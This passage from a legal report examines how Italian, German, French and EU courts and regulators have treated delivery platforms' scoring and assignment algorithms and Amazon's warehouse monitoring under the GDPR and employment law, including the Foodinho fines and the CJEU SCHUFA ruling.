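Hiessl suggests that such difficulties may explain why some courts set a high significance threshold. If Article 22 doesn't cover matching, nobody has to work out how a person could review it. But drivers then also lose the right to an explanation, because the Court of Appeal made that right depend on Article 22 applying. The court's lower threshold protects the right to information, but doesn't settle whether the platforms may lawfully use the systems they must explain.

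A ban might not benefit drivers. Without automated matching they might wait longer for rides, and a human dispatcher could have favourites. Hiessl observes that most workers in such cases have asked for information, not a declaration that the software is illegal. On appeal, even the drivers whom Uber had deactivated asked for information instead. As long as claimants do not ask courts to prohibit these systems, companies have little reason to raise the exceptions, and judges can keep deciding cases without ruling on them.

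## Italian regulators and courts after the Bologna ruling (2021–2026)

The Amsterdam drivers had to request explanations individually, and could do so only for decisions covered by Article 22. Italian riders gained another way to get explanations in 2022, when a new statute required companies to explain their automated systems to workers and unions. Unions wanted to enforce the statute through the fast procedure that labour courts use against employers, so it mattered whether riders had any claim to employment protection.

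### How riders came under employment law

Article 2094 of the Italian Civil Code defines an employee as someone who works for pay under an employer's direction. Article 2 of Legislative Decree 81/2015 extends the rules on employees to people who are self-employed on paper but do personal, continuous work that the client organises, which Italian lawyers call "hetero-organised" work. In January 2020 the Corte di Cassazione applied Article 2 to riders for Foodora, a German delivery company, according to *Controvento* (2026), a litigation manual by NIdiL CGIL, the CGIL union for workers without standard contracts.

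A Palermo judge, Paola Marino, went further that November and ruled that Marco Tuttolomondo, a rider for the Spanish platform Glovo, was a full employee. Glovo had disconnected him from its app without notice. L’Indipendente's *Riders, sentenza storica* (2020) reports that he was the first Italian rider to win a permanent full-time contract with hourly pay instead of a fee per delivery. Bollettino ADAPT's *Lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale e subordinazione* adds that Glovo owed him the pay he had lost since the disconnection. Riders had to book shifts in advance, although Glovo had presented them as free to choose their hours. Those with higher scores booked first and gradually filled the calendar. The judge treated this scoring as a way of penalising riders who did not follow the company's rules.

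Turin judges reached the same conclusion about other Glovo riders in 2022 and 2023. In February 2023 a Milan court ordered Glovo to take back a dismissed rider at €1,400 a month, according to Eurofound's *Milan court rules in favour of rider against Glovo* (2023). After labour inspections, other Milan rulings that year classified riders for Deliveroo, Glovo and Uber Eats as hetero-organised, so the platforms owed social security contributions as they would for employees. NIdiL CGIL lists an October 2025 Corte di Cassazione judgment against Glovo among the rulings that confirmed these protections.

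Under Article 2, a judge has to ask who organises the work, which makes the software central to the case. Booking windows, scores and automatic assignment are all evidence on that question. The 2026 Dutch ruling on Uber depended instead on each driver's own circumstances.

The classification also let unions use Article 28 of the Workers' Statute, a fast procedure for challenging anti-union conduct. A Florence court had denied them this procedure in February 2021, but at the next stage of the case, that November, it found that Deliveroo had acted unlawfully by imposing a collective agreement signed with a rival union, UGL.

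### The 2021 fines on Foodinho and Deliveroo

In June 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million, and in July it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. It did not need to settle anyone's employment status to do so. Hiessl calls these the first decisions of their kind by a European data protection authority.

Foodinho recorded each rider's location every 15 seconds, and Deliveroo did so every 12 seconds, or 1,200 times in a four-hour shift. IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy* reports that the Garante found Deliveroo had used location data beyond its proper purpose and had not been open about the algorithms that managed its roughly 8,000 riders. The decisions also dealt with a false statement to riders that no decisions were automated.

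Glovo and Deliveroo assigned orders with programs called Jarvis and Frank, respectively. Software also used scores to decide when riders could book shifts. Foodinho argued that these decisions were not solely automated, because people had set the parameters and could correct the results. The Garante rejected this, and Hiessl notes that the corrections concerned only a small minority of riders. Accepting the argument would have left Article 22 with little to cover, since people choose the settings of almost any program, and choosing them does not involve reviewing individual riders' cases.

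Uber had at least claimed that its staff reviewed each case. For most Glovo riders, nobody reviewed the individual decision at all.

According to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news site, Foodinho had also failed to ensure that its scoring was accurate, to give riders a way to challenge decisions, and to protect their right to human intervention. Article 22(3) imposes the last two duties. The Garante therefore concentrated on the safeguards that must accompany automated assignment, whereas the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt only with explanations. The Garante ordered both companies to change their algorithms and the information they gave riders, but did not prohibit automated assignment.

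Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled it as disproportionate. In September 2023 the Corte di Cassazione overturned that judgment and sent the case back, reasoning that a court can reduce a fine it considers too high instead of cancelling it. The dispute concerned the size of the fine more than whether Foodinho had broken the law.

### A dead rider's account and the 2024 fine

In October 2022 the rider Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Glovo. The company then sent his account a deactivation message. The Garante opened an investigation after newspapers reported this. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), Foodinho told the inspectors that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent its usual message by mistake. Foodinho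 also said that staff had to select a reason for every deactivation, and that the employee had chosen "other" because the list did not include death.

The inspectors found that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861. The number of blocked accounts exceeded the number of active riders that year, about 36,500, perhaps because it includes repeated blocks or dormant accounts. The company blocked accounts for reasons such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash. Software sent the first notice, and staff later checked whether the rider had fixed the problem.

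When Foodinho suspected a rider of fraud, it emailed the rider and suspended the account while it waited for a reply. Staff decided whether to accept the reply, but if none came within six days, a second email ended the relationship. Riders therefore had a chance to respond, which Uber could not show it had given three of its drivers. But they could lose several days' work before anyone read their reply.

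The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. It objected, among other things, to the standardised messages sent to riders who had lost access to their accounts, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The company had also tracked riders outside working hours and used facial recognition, according to MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024). Foodinho said it had used facial recognition from November 2020 until July 2022, a period that fell mostly after the first fine.

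Enforcement Tracker (2024), a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches by Foodinho of the same Article 22 safeguards as in 2021 and of an Italian rule that forbids platforms to exclude riders, or give them less work, for refusing deliveries. The second fine for similar conduct suggests the first had limited effect. Changes were slow this time too. According to Centro Diritti Umani's *Business and human rights*, Foodinho asked for more time on technical grounds, and the Garante extended the deadline for deleting facial data from 30 to 120 days and for most other changes from 60 to 150.

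### Article 1-bis: information without a request

Legislative Decree 104/2022 added Article 1-bis to Legislative Decree 152/1997, which covers employers' duty to inform workers. Italy adopted the 2022 decree in response to an EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions but went further than the directive required, as Stabile (2023) explains in *Le ultime modifiche in materia di obblighi informativi nel rapporto di lavoro*.

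Under the original text, an employer had to disclose any automated system that provided information relevant to hiring, assigning tasks, evaluating performance or ending the working relationship. The employer also had to explain the system's purpose and logic, the main parameters used to program or train it, and how people could check and correct its decisions. For a delivery platform, this included how the software chose a rider for an order and calculated the fee.

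Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read it, Article 1-bis originally covered software that only advised a manager, and the employer had to provide the information without waiting for a dispute.

Employers also owe the information to unions. According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Obblighi informativi in materia di algoritmo e condotta antisindacale*, company-level union representatives can claim it, or, where there are none, the local offices of the most representative national unions. Access through local offices matters for riders, who seldom have representatives inside the company. A union can also ask how a system treats the whole workforce without finding a rider who is willing to sue.

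Parliament narrowed Article 1-bis within a year. Decree-Law 48/2023, converted into Law 85/2023, limited the duty to "fully" automated systems and added an exception for industrial and commercial secrets. *L’informativa sulla trasparenza algoritmica* (2023) describes a fully automated decision system as one that makes decisions without requiring human intervention. On that reading, a company that has an employee approve each recommendation may owe no information under the article. This gives companies an incentive to claim that a human was involved, as Article 22 does.

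The amended wording leaves room for a broader reading because it still refers to systems that provide "indications" relevant to managing workers. A program can produce a score without human help even if a manager then decides what to do with it, so one could argue that only the scoring has to be fully automated. Recchia (2023), in *Condizioni di lavoro trasparenti, prevedibili e giustiziabili*, compares the article to Cinderella's coach and asks whether it has lost its force.

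### Unions enforce the duty

The first ruling came before the amendment. In December 2022 three CGIL unions asked Uber Eats for information about the systems that managed its riders, and the company refused because it believed the legal conditions were not met. In an order published in early April 2023, a Palermo court held that the refusal was anti-union conduct and told Uber Eats to disclose the information.

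The court did not mention the GDPR. Once it had decided that Article 1-bis applied, it did not need to ask whether each decision was solely automated or how badly it affected a rider. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on Uber and Ola in the same week, had to answer those questions for each system.

The same unions had asked Foodinho for information, and that case came before Judge Marino in June 2023, after the amendment took effect. According to Sgroi (2023), in *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti*, she held that refusing the unions was still unlawful under the new text, except for information the law protects from disclosure. The narrower wording did not help the company, probably because nobody approves each delivery offer or booking time. The wording could matter far more in an office or warehouse where a manager approves the software's suggestions.

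Foodinho had sent the unions some of the information after they sued, while denying that they had a right to it. In a parallel case in Turin, it argued that the Workers' Statute procedure applied only to disputes about employees and that its riders were self-employed. The decree, Tribunale di Torino (2023), shows that Foodinho relied on a 2018 Milan judgment and a 2019 Turin appeal ruling. The 2019 ruling was a weak authority because it was the Foodora decision that the Corte di Cassazione had reviewed in 2020 when it extended employment protections to riders. The Turin court ruled against Foodinho in August 2023.

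How much a company may still keep secret is disputed. NIdiL CGIL maintains that judges have barred companies from citing trade secrecy to refuse disclosure when workers' fundamental rights are at stake. But the June 2023 decision expressly excepted protected information, so the union's claim overstates at least that ruling. The Amsterdam court set a more definite standard by requiring disclosure of at least the factors and their aggregate weights.

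Foodinho contested the June 2023 order, and the Palermo court confirmed it only in December 2025. Orders under Article 28 take effect immediately and remain enforceable while the company contests them, so the delay did not suspend the duty to disclose. But the dispute remained unresolved for two and a half years, a long time for software that a company can update every week.

*Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU* (Gaudio, 2024) argues that unions are better placed than individual workers to bring such cases, and that lawsuits can also mobilise workers and strengthen unions' bargaining position. The Italian cases support this argument, but the law limits which unions can sue. Foodinho pointed out that only eight of its Palermo riders belonged to NIdiL and none to the other two unions, and said that its main counterpart was UGL. The judges instead considered CGIL's national standing and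 its record of negotiation and litigation, so a new riders' collective with 500 members in one city might not qualify.

### When rewarding productivity is discrimination

In November 2023 the same three unions won a second kind of case against Foodinho in Palermo. Judge Fabio Montalto held that Glovo's "excellence score", which gave some riders earlier access to the booking calendar, was indirectly discriminatory (Tribunale di Palermo (2023)).

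The Bologna judge had ruled against a penalty for missed shifts that made no exception for strikes. The Palermo judge ruled against two rewards, one for completing many deliveries and one for working at times of high demand. The Palermo ruling goes further because most performance scores reward people who do more work.

The Garante's 2024 decision shows how Foodinho calculated the score. It covered a rider's last 28 days of use and had four components, each on a scale from 0 to 5, with weights that differed by city. These were the weights in Florence:

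| Component | What it measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Deliveries completed | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Work in the six busiest hours, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner | 17% |
| No-show | Booked slots without a check-in | 5% |

Foodinho also rescaled riders' scores to fill the whole scale. If every rider in a city scored between 4 and 5, the lowest score became 0 and the highest stayed at 5. Recent work counted for more than older work.

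Suppose, ignoring the extra weight for recent work, that two Florence riders each have 4 for contribution, 4 for customer rating and 5 for no-show. One works every weekend dinner and gets 5 for high-demand slots. The other looks after a disabled parent in the evenings and gets 0. Their weighted scores are 4.22 and 3.37. If scores in the city run from 2.5 to 4.5, stretching that range to 0–5 changes the two scores to about 4.3 and 2.2. The high-demand component is 17% of the weighted score, but it leaves the second rider about two points out of five behind the first, and the second rider could have to book much later as a result.

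Foodinho replied that the score affected only the choice of slots, not the number of orders, and that few slots ever filled up. The judge answered that choosing one's hours first is an advantage in itself, and that by Foodinho's own account some slots did fill up. He also noted that Foodinho had defended its no-show penalty as a way to protect riders who wanted the slot, which made sense only if slots were scarce.

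The judge held that not knowing its riders' personal circumstances did not excuse the company. It had made riders compete and deliberately ignored differences that affected their ability to do so. He found that this disadvantaged riders with disabilities, older riders and those with family responsibilities. As in Bologna, the legal basis is less clear for carers, because the decree he relied on does not list caring for relatives as a protected ground.

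The judge also found religious discrimination, at least against Jewish riders who observe the Sabbath. This part of the reasoning depends on the season, because the Sabbath ends at nightfall on Saturday, which in Palermo comes well before dinner in winter but during dinner in June.

The unions again named no individual victims and produced no statistics. Foodinho objected that the harm was hypothetical, but the judge replied that a real and concrete potential for harm was enough. De Petris (2024) sees the ruling as evidence that discrimination law can deal with automated management, and thinks it could push companies to reconsider how they organise work.

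A productivity score could still be lawful under the ruling, because indirect discrimination can be justified. Foodinho offered no business reason and repeatedly said the score existed for the riders' own benefit. A platform could argue that it needs enough riders on Saturday evenings and that early booking is the least harmful way to attract them. It would then have to explain why higher pay for those hours would not work as well.

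### The Milan proceedings of 2023–2026

Milan courts have dealt with the platforms mainly over matters that had little to do with algorithms. When Uber Eats closed its Italian business in 2023, three CGIL unions sued, and the court ordered the company to withdraw the terminations and follow the procedure for collective redundancies (Tribunale di Milano (2023)). In 2025 the court ordered Glovo to protect riders from extreme heat.

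In February 2026, as part of a criminal investigation into labour exploitation, Milan prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial control, in which a court-appointed administrator works with management to end illegal practices. Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) reports that the prosecutors accused the company of exploiting the need of its roughly 40,000 riders across Italy through low pay, poor safety and the way the algorithm organised their work.

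Foodinho asked for the control to end in June, according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*. It offered to raise minimum pay from €10 to €14 an hour and from €2.50 to €3 per delivery. The prosecutors objected that the company's software counted hours in "adjusted effective time", which was based on the time spent on deliveries and left out waiting between orders. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo*, writes that the prosecutors viewed the offer as a Trojan horse.

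The prosecutors examined the June earnings of about 26,000 riders. They calculated that Foodinho had counted about 855,000 hours, or 71.4% of the time riders had worked, leaving about 13 unpaid hours per rider that month. At that ratio, a rider who earned only the guaranteed minimum of €14 an hour would receive about €10 for each hour logged in. The prosecutors said that more than half of the riders fell short of €14, while Foodinho said that practically all of them reached it.

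This disagreement depends on whether being logged in counts as work. A logged-in rider may be waiting outside a restaurant with no other way to earn, or may be using two apps at once and refusing most orders. Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l'istanza del pm* (2026) carries a headline saying that a Turin court recently held that riders must be paid for waiting time. Prosecutor Paolo Storari called the pay algorithm "completely opaque" because workers could neither understand nor check it. An administrator inside the company is probably better placed to test the formula than a rider with an access request.

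Deliveroo reached an agreement with the same prosecutor in August 2026. It also promised at least €14 an hour, calculated on "estimated active time", according to Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026). Storari therefore accepted a rate that still depends on a company's estimate, although the two formulas may count waiting time differently.

He had also asked Judge Roberto Crepaldi to make Foodinho hire its riders as employees. Crepaldi refused on 21 September 2026 because employment status is a matter for the labour courts, but he kept the judicial control in place. NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* explains that, in his view, prosecutors may seek to guarantee minimum pay but not to determine the form of the contract. The prosecutors appealed, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello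 al Riesame contro l’ordinanza del gip* (2026), published two days after the ruling.

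## Amazon's warehouse monitoring before German and French authorities

The dispute over Amazon's warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, was about whether an employer may measure people as closely as Amazon did. The workers were ordinary employees and knew that their scanners recorded their work, so nobody had to prove employment status or uncover a hidden system. Their complaint differed from the one Milan prosecutors made about Glovo's pay algorithm, which was partly that riders could not check it.

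On 9 February 2023 the Administrative Court of Hanover held that Amazon could monitor its warehouse workers, and lifted a ban issued by Lower Saxony's data protection authority. That December France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over similar monitoring. Two years later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and accepted the three indicators that the CNIL had declared illegal.

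### How Amazon used the data in Winsen

Heuking's *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023) explains that employees in Winsen carried hand-held scanners, which tracked the steps of their work from the arrival of goods to their dispatch. Amazon used this data in two tools. One used live productivity figures to reassign staff, and the other drafted feedback for supervisors to give employees.

An invented example shows why a warehouse might want figures for each person. A lorry leaves in two hours, 900 parcels for it are still unpacked, and ten packers are finishing 300 an hour between them. They need to reach 450. Adding five people who pack at the average rate of 30 an hour would be enough, but so would adding three who each pack 50. Amazon needs live data to spot the delay and individual data to know which three people to move.

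The ban prohibited Amazon from continuously collecting up-to-the-minute data on the quantity and quality of employees' work, and from processing that data further, according to a statement by the Lower Saxony authority (LfD Niedersachsen, *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen*, 2023). It would have deprived both tools of their data.

### The balance between efficiency and pressure

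The Hanover court assessed the monitoring under a general clause in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act that allowed employers to process personal data when the employment relationship made it necessary. German courts treat necessity as a test of proportionality. The monitoring must serve a legitimate aim, the employer must have no equally effective method that is less intrusive, and the burden on employees must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

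According to *Wie schnell arbeiten meine Mitarbeitenden?* (Palenberg, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the court in this case had to weigh Amazon's business interests against the employees' personality rights, which under German law include control over information about oneself. The court found that Amazon's interests prevailed. Amazon monitored openly and measured work rather than private behaviour.

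Employee representatives also gave evidence that helped Amazon. They told the court that they preferred measured results to a supervisor's subjective impression, which they saw as the realistic alternative. An employee whom a supervisor dislikes can point to the figures, which also make it harder for a supervisor's friend to rely on a good reputation.

Barbara Thiel, then head of the Lower Saxony authority, disagreed with the outcome. She said minute-by-minute measurement pressures employees to conform and perform, and that this pressure should outweigh the company's economic interest.

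The testimony doesn't fully resolve her objection. Someone who wants objective feedback may be just as happy with a weekly total as with a record of every minute, since both are measurements. The evidence therefore supports using figures in appraisals more strongly than it supports collecting them continuously. The justification for continuous collection is mainly logistical, because a weekly total would not have shown the delay at 10:40.

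### Advice to a supervisor and Article 22

The court treated the software's draft feedback as a suggestion outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the supervisor decided what to tell the employee. A supervisor could, for example, delete a drafted criticism of someone's low output if they knew that this person had spent the morning training a colleague.

Whether a draft is only advice depends on how often supervisors change it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on Uber's deactivations two months later, wanted evidence of this kind. The Hanover case was less suited to examining the question, because the regulator's ban covered the collection and use of performance data in general. The distinction between advice and a decision has also become less secure since December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled on scores that others rely on.

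Feedback also differs from deactivation in its effects. One critical conversation does not change an employee's job or pay, so it might fall below the significance threshold even if software wrote all of the feedback. A series of poor reviews would be harder to call insignificant if it led an employer not to renew a fixed-term contract.

The Hanover court did not apply Article 22 to task assignment either. Moving an hourly employee from packing to unloading normally doesn't change that day's pay. A ride-hailing driver's income depends on each assignment, which is why the Amsterdam court considered Uber's and Ola's matching systems significant. Employment thus protects workers from some of the harm that would trigger Article 22, but it can also leave them without the article's safeguards. The Hanover ruling offers little help to an employee whom software repeatedly assigns to the heaviest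 work, although that could matter more to them than a small loss of pay.

### What the CNIL objected to in France

The CNIL inspected Amazon France Logistique's offices and two warehouses in November 2019, after press reports about the company's practices, and also received complaints from employees. As in Winsen, the scanners produced data about each worker, and line managers could see the resulting indicators in real time, according to BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine against Amazon France Logistique*.

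The CNIL objected to three indicators in Amazon's scanner system and to how long Amazon kept the data, but not to the system as a whole, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator's summary of its decision of 27 December 2023. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business required precise monitoring of goods and of each employee's situation. Supervisors could use live data to see who needed help or whom to reassign.

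Amazon relied on its legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data. Under Article 6, this ground applies only if the processing is necessary for the company's interest and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The CNIL concluded that the three indicators failed this test. The Conseil d'État disagreed on all three, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports.

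| Indicator | What it recorded | CNIL's objection | Conseil d'État's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one during storage | Monitored every storage action to the second | Helped to find handling errors and did not dictate how fast people worked |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for more than ten minutes | Could make employees justify any interruption | Ignored shorter pauses and did not govern statutory breaks |
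| "Latency under ten minutes" | An interruption of one to ten minutes | Could make employees justify even very short interruptions | Covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

The Stow Machine Gun indicator flagged people for working too quickly, on the theory that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. It applied to only one of four "direct tasks" in the warehouse, which also counted in its favour.

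The two institutions described the latency indicator differently. The CNIL's summary mentions any interruption of one to ten minutes, while the Conseil d'État relied on the indicator's limited use around breaks. A four-minute pause in scanning in the middle of the morning would be recorded only under the CNIL's description, while a four-minute delay after lunch would be recorded under both. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how much of the working day Amazon watched, which affected how intrusive the monitoring appeared.

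### Why keeping the data was still unlawful

Amazon kept all the scanner data and indicators for every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. Someone who scans 250 items an hour for seven hours a day would produce 38,500 scans over 22 shifts. The CNIL considered that live data and statistics for each employee, aggregated by week for example, would be enough to plan work, offer help, assess performance and identify training needs. In the example of the late lorry, a manager could find the delay in the live data and choose the fastest packers from their weekly averages, without looking up what any of them did on a particular day three weeks earlier.

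The Conseil d'État agreed with the regulator on this point. On 23 December 2025 it held that Amazon had breached the principle of data minimisation by keeping the indicators indiscriminately for 31 days for a variety of purposes, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from an association of supreme administrative courts. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows this principle, and Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for the full period. PPC Land reports that the court called this "serious negligence".

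ThePrint's *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* reports that Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect" and appealed in March 2024. But Amazon did not contest several smaller breaches. Until April 2020, it did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. It also gave employees and visitors too little information about video surveillance, and several users of the surveillance software shared one account with a weak password. These breaches contributed to the remaining €15 million. Amazon was therefore less open about its monitoring in France than the Hanover ruling might suggest.

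### Why the authorities reached different results

The Conseil d'État's judgment brought the German and French outcomes closer together than the original decisions had been. Both courts allowed Amazon to measure individual employees during their shifts. Much of the remaining difference comes from what each regulator had challenged. The Lower Saxony authority prohibited continuous, up-to-the-minute collection, so a court that accepted live data as necessary for running the warehouse had a strong reason to lift the ban. The CNIL examined indicators, uses and retention periods separately, so nearly half its fine could stand even though it lost on all three indicators.

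The purpose of each figure also mattered more in the French case. A supervisor who sees a long period of inactivity as it happens may learn that a scanner has broken or that someone needs help. A month later, the record is mainly useful for judging the employee. The CNIL held that appraisal and training did not justify recording every inactive period of more than ten minutes. In Winsen, Amazon used the same data for both reassignment and feedback, but needing live data for reassignment does not mean that feedback requires equally detailed records.

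The authorities also had different evidence about workers' experience. In Hanover, employee representatives spoke in favour of measured performance. The CNIL had complaints from employees, and concluded that the monitoring put several thousand people under continuous pressure and that the constraints on them gave Amazon an advantage over its competitors. Neither source is representative, since satisfied employees rarely complain to a regulator and employee representatives may not share the views of temporary staff or people who have left. A survey of the whole workforce, or a comparison of stress and injuries in warehouses with different levels of monitoring, would have been more informative.

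The Conseil d'État considered whether the indicators threatened working conditions that respect employees' health and safety, and found no excessive harm. According to PPC Land, the court relied largely on how the indicators worked, such as the ten-minute limit. How an indicator works is easier to verify than a feeling of pressure, but this approach may miss the combined effect of several indicators that each look modest.

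Critics of the monitoring emphasise that combined effect. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a commentary on the CNIL's original decision, argues that Amazon could run its warehouses without collecting so much personal data. Thiel criticised the Hanover ruling on similar grounds, weighing the pressure of being measured all day rather than the intrusiveness of any single figure. The Conseil d'État has since rejected part of the French decision on which the commentary relied, though the finding on retention supports the commentary's central argument about minimisation.

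The strongest argument for the Hanover ruling is that the regulator's ban was too broad. It would have stopped Amazon from using live data on individual workers even to move them to where they were needed, which the CNIL accepted. The ruling is less convincing as a general approval of performance monitoring. An employer that monitors secretly, or whose staff object to the measurements, would lack one of the facts that helped Amazon.

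### An appeal and a missing law

The Hanover court gave permission to appeal, and the Lower Saxony authority appealed, according to CORRECTIV's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by December 2026.

The law behind the ruling has since changed. On 30 March 2023, seven weeks after the Hanover judgment, the EU Court of Justice cast doubt on German rules about employee data in a case from the state of Hesse. According to LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, Germany's Federal Labour Court held on 8 May 2025 that the general clause in the Federal Data Protection Act was too vague to meet the GDPR's requirements and could not serve as a legal basis.

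The Hanover court and the regulator agreed in 2023 that parliament should write clear rules on employee data. A government bill lapsed at the end of 2024. In mid-2025 the government said it would soon resume work on a law, but the regulators' working group heard nothing further that year. Without such a law, the appeal court would probably have to judge Amazon's monitoring under the GDPR's own legal grounds, including the legitimate-interest test that the Conseil d'État applied. The French judgment does not bind the German appeal court. The EU Court of Justice could have given both countries a common answer, but the Conseil d'État declined Amazon's request to refer the case there.

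## The EU Court of Justice on scores and explanations (2023–2025)

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in two disputes about credit checks, one over a refused loan and the other over a phone contract for €10 a month. It did not get to rule on Amazon's monitoring, but its reading of Articles 15 and 22 is binding across the EU. That reading also governs a driver's claim, because the GDPR's definition of profiling covers predictions about someone's performance at work and reliability as well as their finances.

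*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines how courts and data protection authorities across the EU have applied the right to an explanation. It identifies unsettled questions about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against other interests. The two Amsterdam courts, for example, disagreed about whether Uber must explain how it matches drivers with passengers. The CJEU's 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA widened the range of decisions that Article 22 covers. Its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria dealt with the content of explanations and with trade secrets.

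### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay loans. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the company gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

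Uber had defended its fraud software in a similar way, by pointing to the people who acted on the result. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court said a decision can be any act that significantly affects someone, including the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To show that the score significantly affected borrowers, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

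This reasoning changes the stage at which a court looks for human involvement. The Amsterdam judges had asked whether Uber's staff meaningfully reviewed the final decision to close an account, whereas the CJEU examined the machine-generated score. A bank employee's review of the loan application matters only as evidence of how much the bank relied on that score.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation. The bank might have to, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Two companies could then avoid much of Article 22 by having one score people and the other reject them.

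Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law, which regulated the use of credit scores, validly authorised SCHUFA to produce them. The CJEU added that a national law can authorise automated decisions only with safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and a right to human intervention. It left the German court to apply this standard and, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

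### Vendor ratings and internal fraud scores

In *Scores as Decisions?*, Aza (2024) considers SCHUFA significant for algorithmic decisions at work, although the CJEU did not discuss workers. The closest parallel is a rating that an employer buys from an outside vendor. If a delivery platform buys a reliability rating for each applicant and rejects almost everyone rated below 40, then under SCHUFA the vendor has made an automated decision about the applicant and has to explain it on request.

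That assumes the vendor is a "controller", as SCHUFA was. The GDPR uses this term for an organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. A vendor that only runs software on the platform's instructions is a "processor", and the platform itself is then responsible for the rating. An applicant who doesn't know which arrangement applies would be wise to write to both companies.

A vendor that is a controller also needs an exception to Article 22, but it usually has no contract with the applicant. The English text of the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might let the vendor rely on the platform's contract. The Dutch text refers to "the" controller, which suggests that the vendor needs its own contract.

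The ruling is harder to apply to an internal fraud score. Uber held both the software's findings and its reviewers' files, so a driver did not have to seek an explanation from two companies that each held only part of it. The law firm CMS similarly argues in *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI* that the internal risk analyses of Microsoft Purview, a data management tool, differ from SCHUFA's external assessments. However, the CJEU's definition of a decision does not depend on how many companies are involved.

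The difference would matter to driver 3 in the Uber deactivation case, who lost the right to an explanation because someone had interviewed the driver before closing the account. If Uber closed nearly every account with a bad score, whatever drivers said in interviews, driver 3 could now argue that the fraud score was itself a decision, citing the CJEU's refusal to treat a score as a mere preparatory act. Uber would reply that the CJEU was concerned about three-party arrangements. Both arguments are reasonable, and the CJEU has not chosen between them. An employee could make the same argument as driver 3 about the feedback that Amazon's software drafted for supervisors in Winsen.

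### How much reliance is enough

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not define it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The CJEU also wrote that the score "plays a determining role", which may be a stricter test. "Almost all cases" describes what happened with SCHUFA's scores and is not a minimum.

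Suppose a platform's software marks 1,000 drivers as high-risk and staff close 980 of their accounts. This is close to the facts of SCHUFA. If staff close 700, the mark still has a large influence, since they close hardly any unmarked accounts, but they also overrule it in three cases out of ten. A judge could reasonably decide either way. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, suggests that a company that also relies heavily on other factors may fall below the threshold, and notes the lack of guidance.

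How far a decision relies on a score can also depend on whose case the court examines. A recruiter who never opens applications rated below 40 and reads the rest carefully relies completely on the score to reject the first group, but perhaps very little on it when hiring from the second. An average across all applicants would hide this difference. The CJEU looked at what happened to people with an insufficient score, which suggests that the rejected applicant's position should count.

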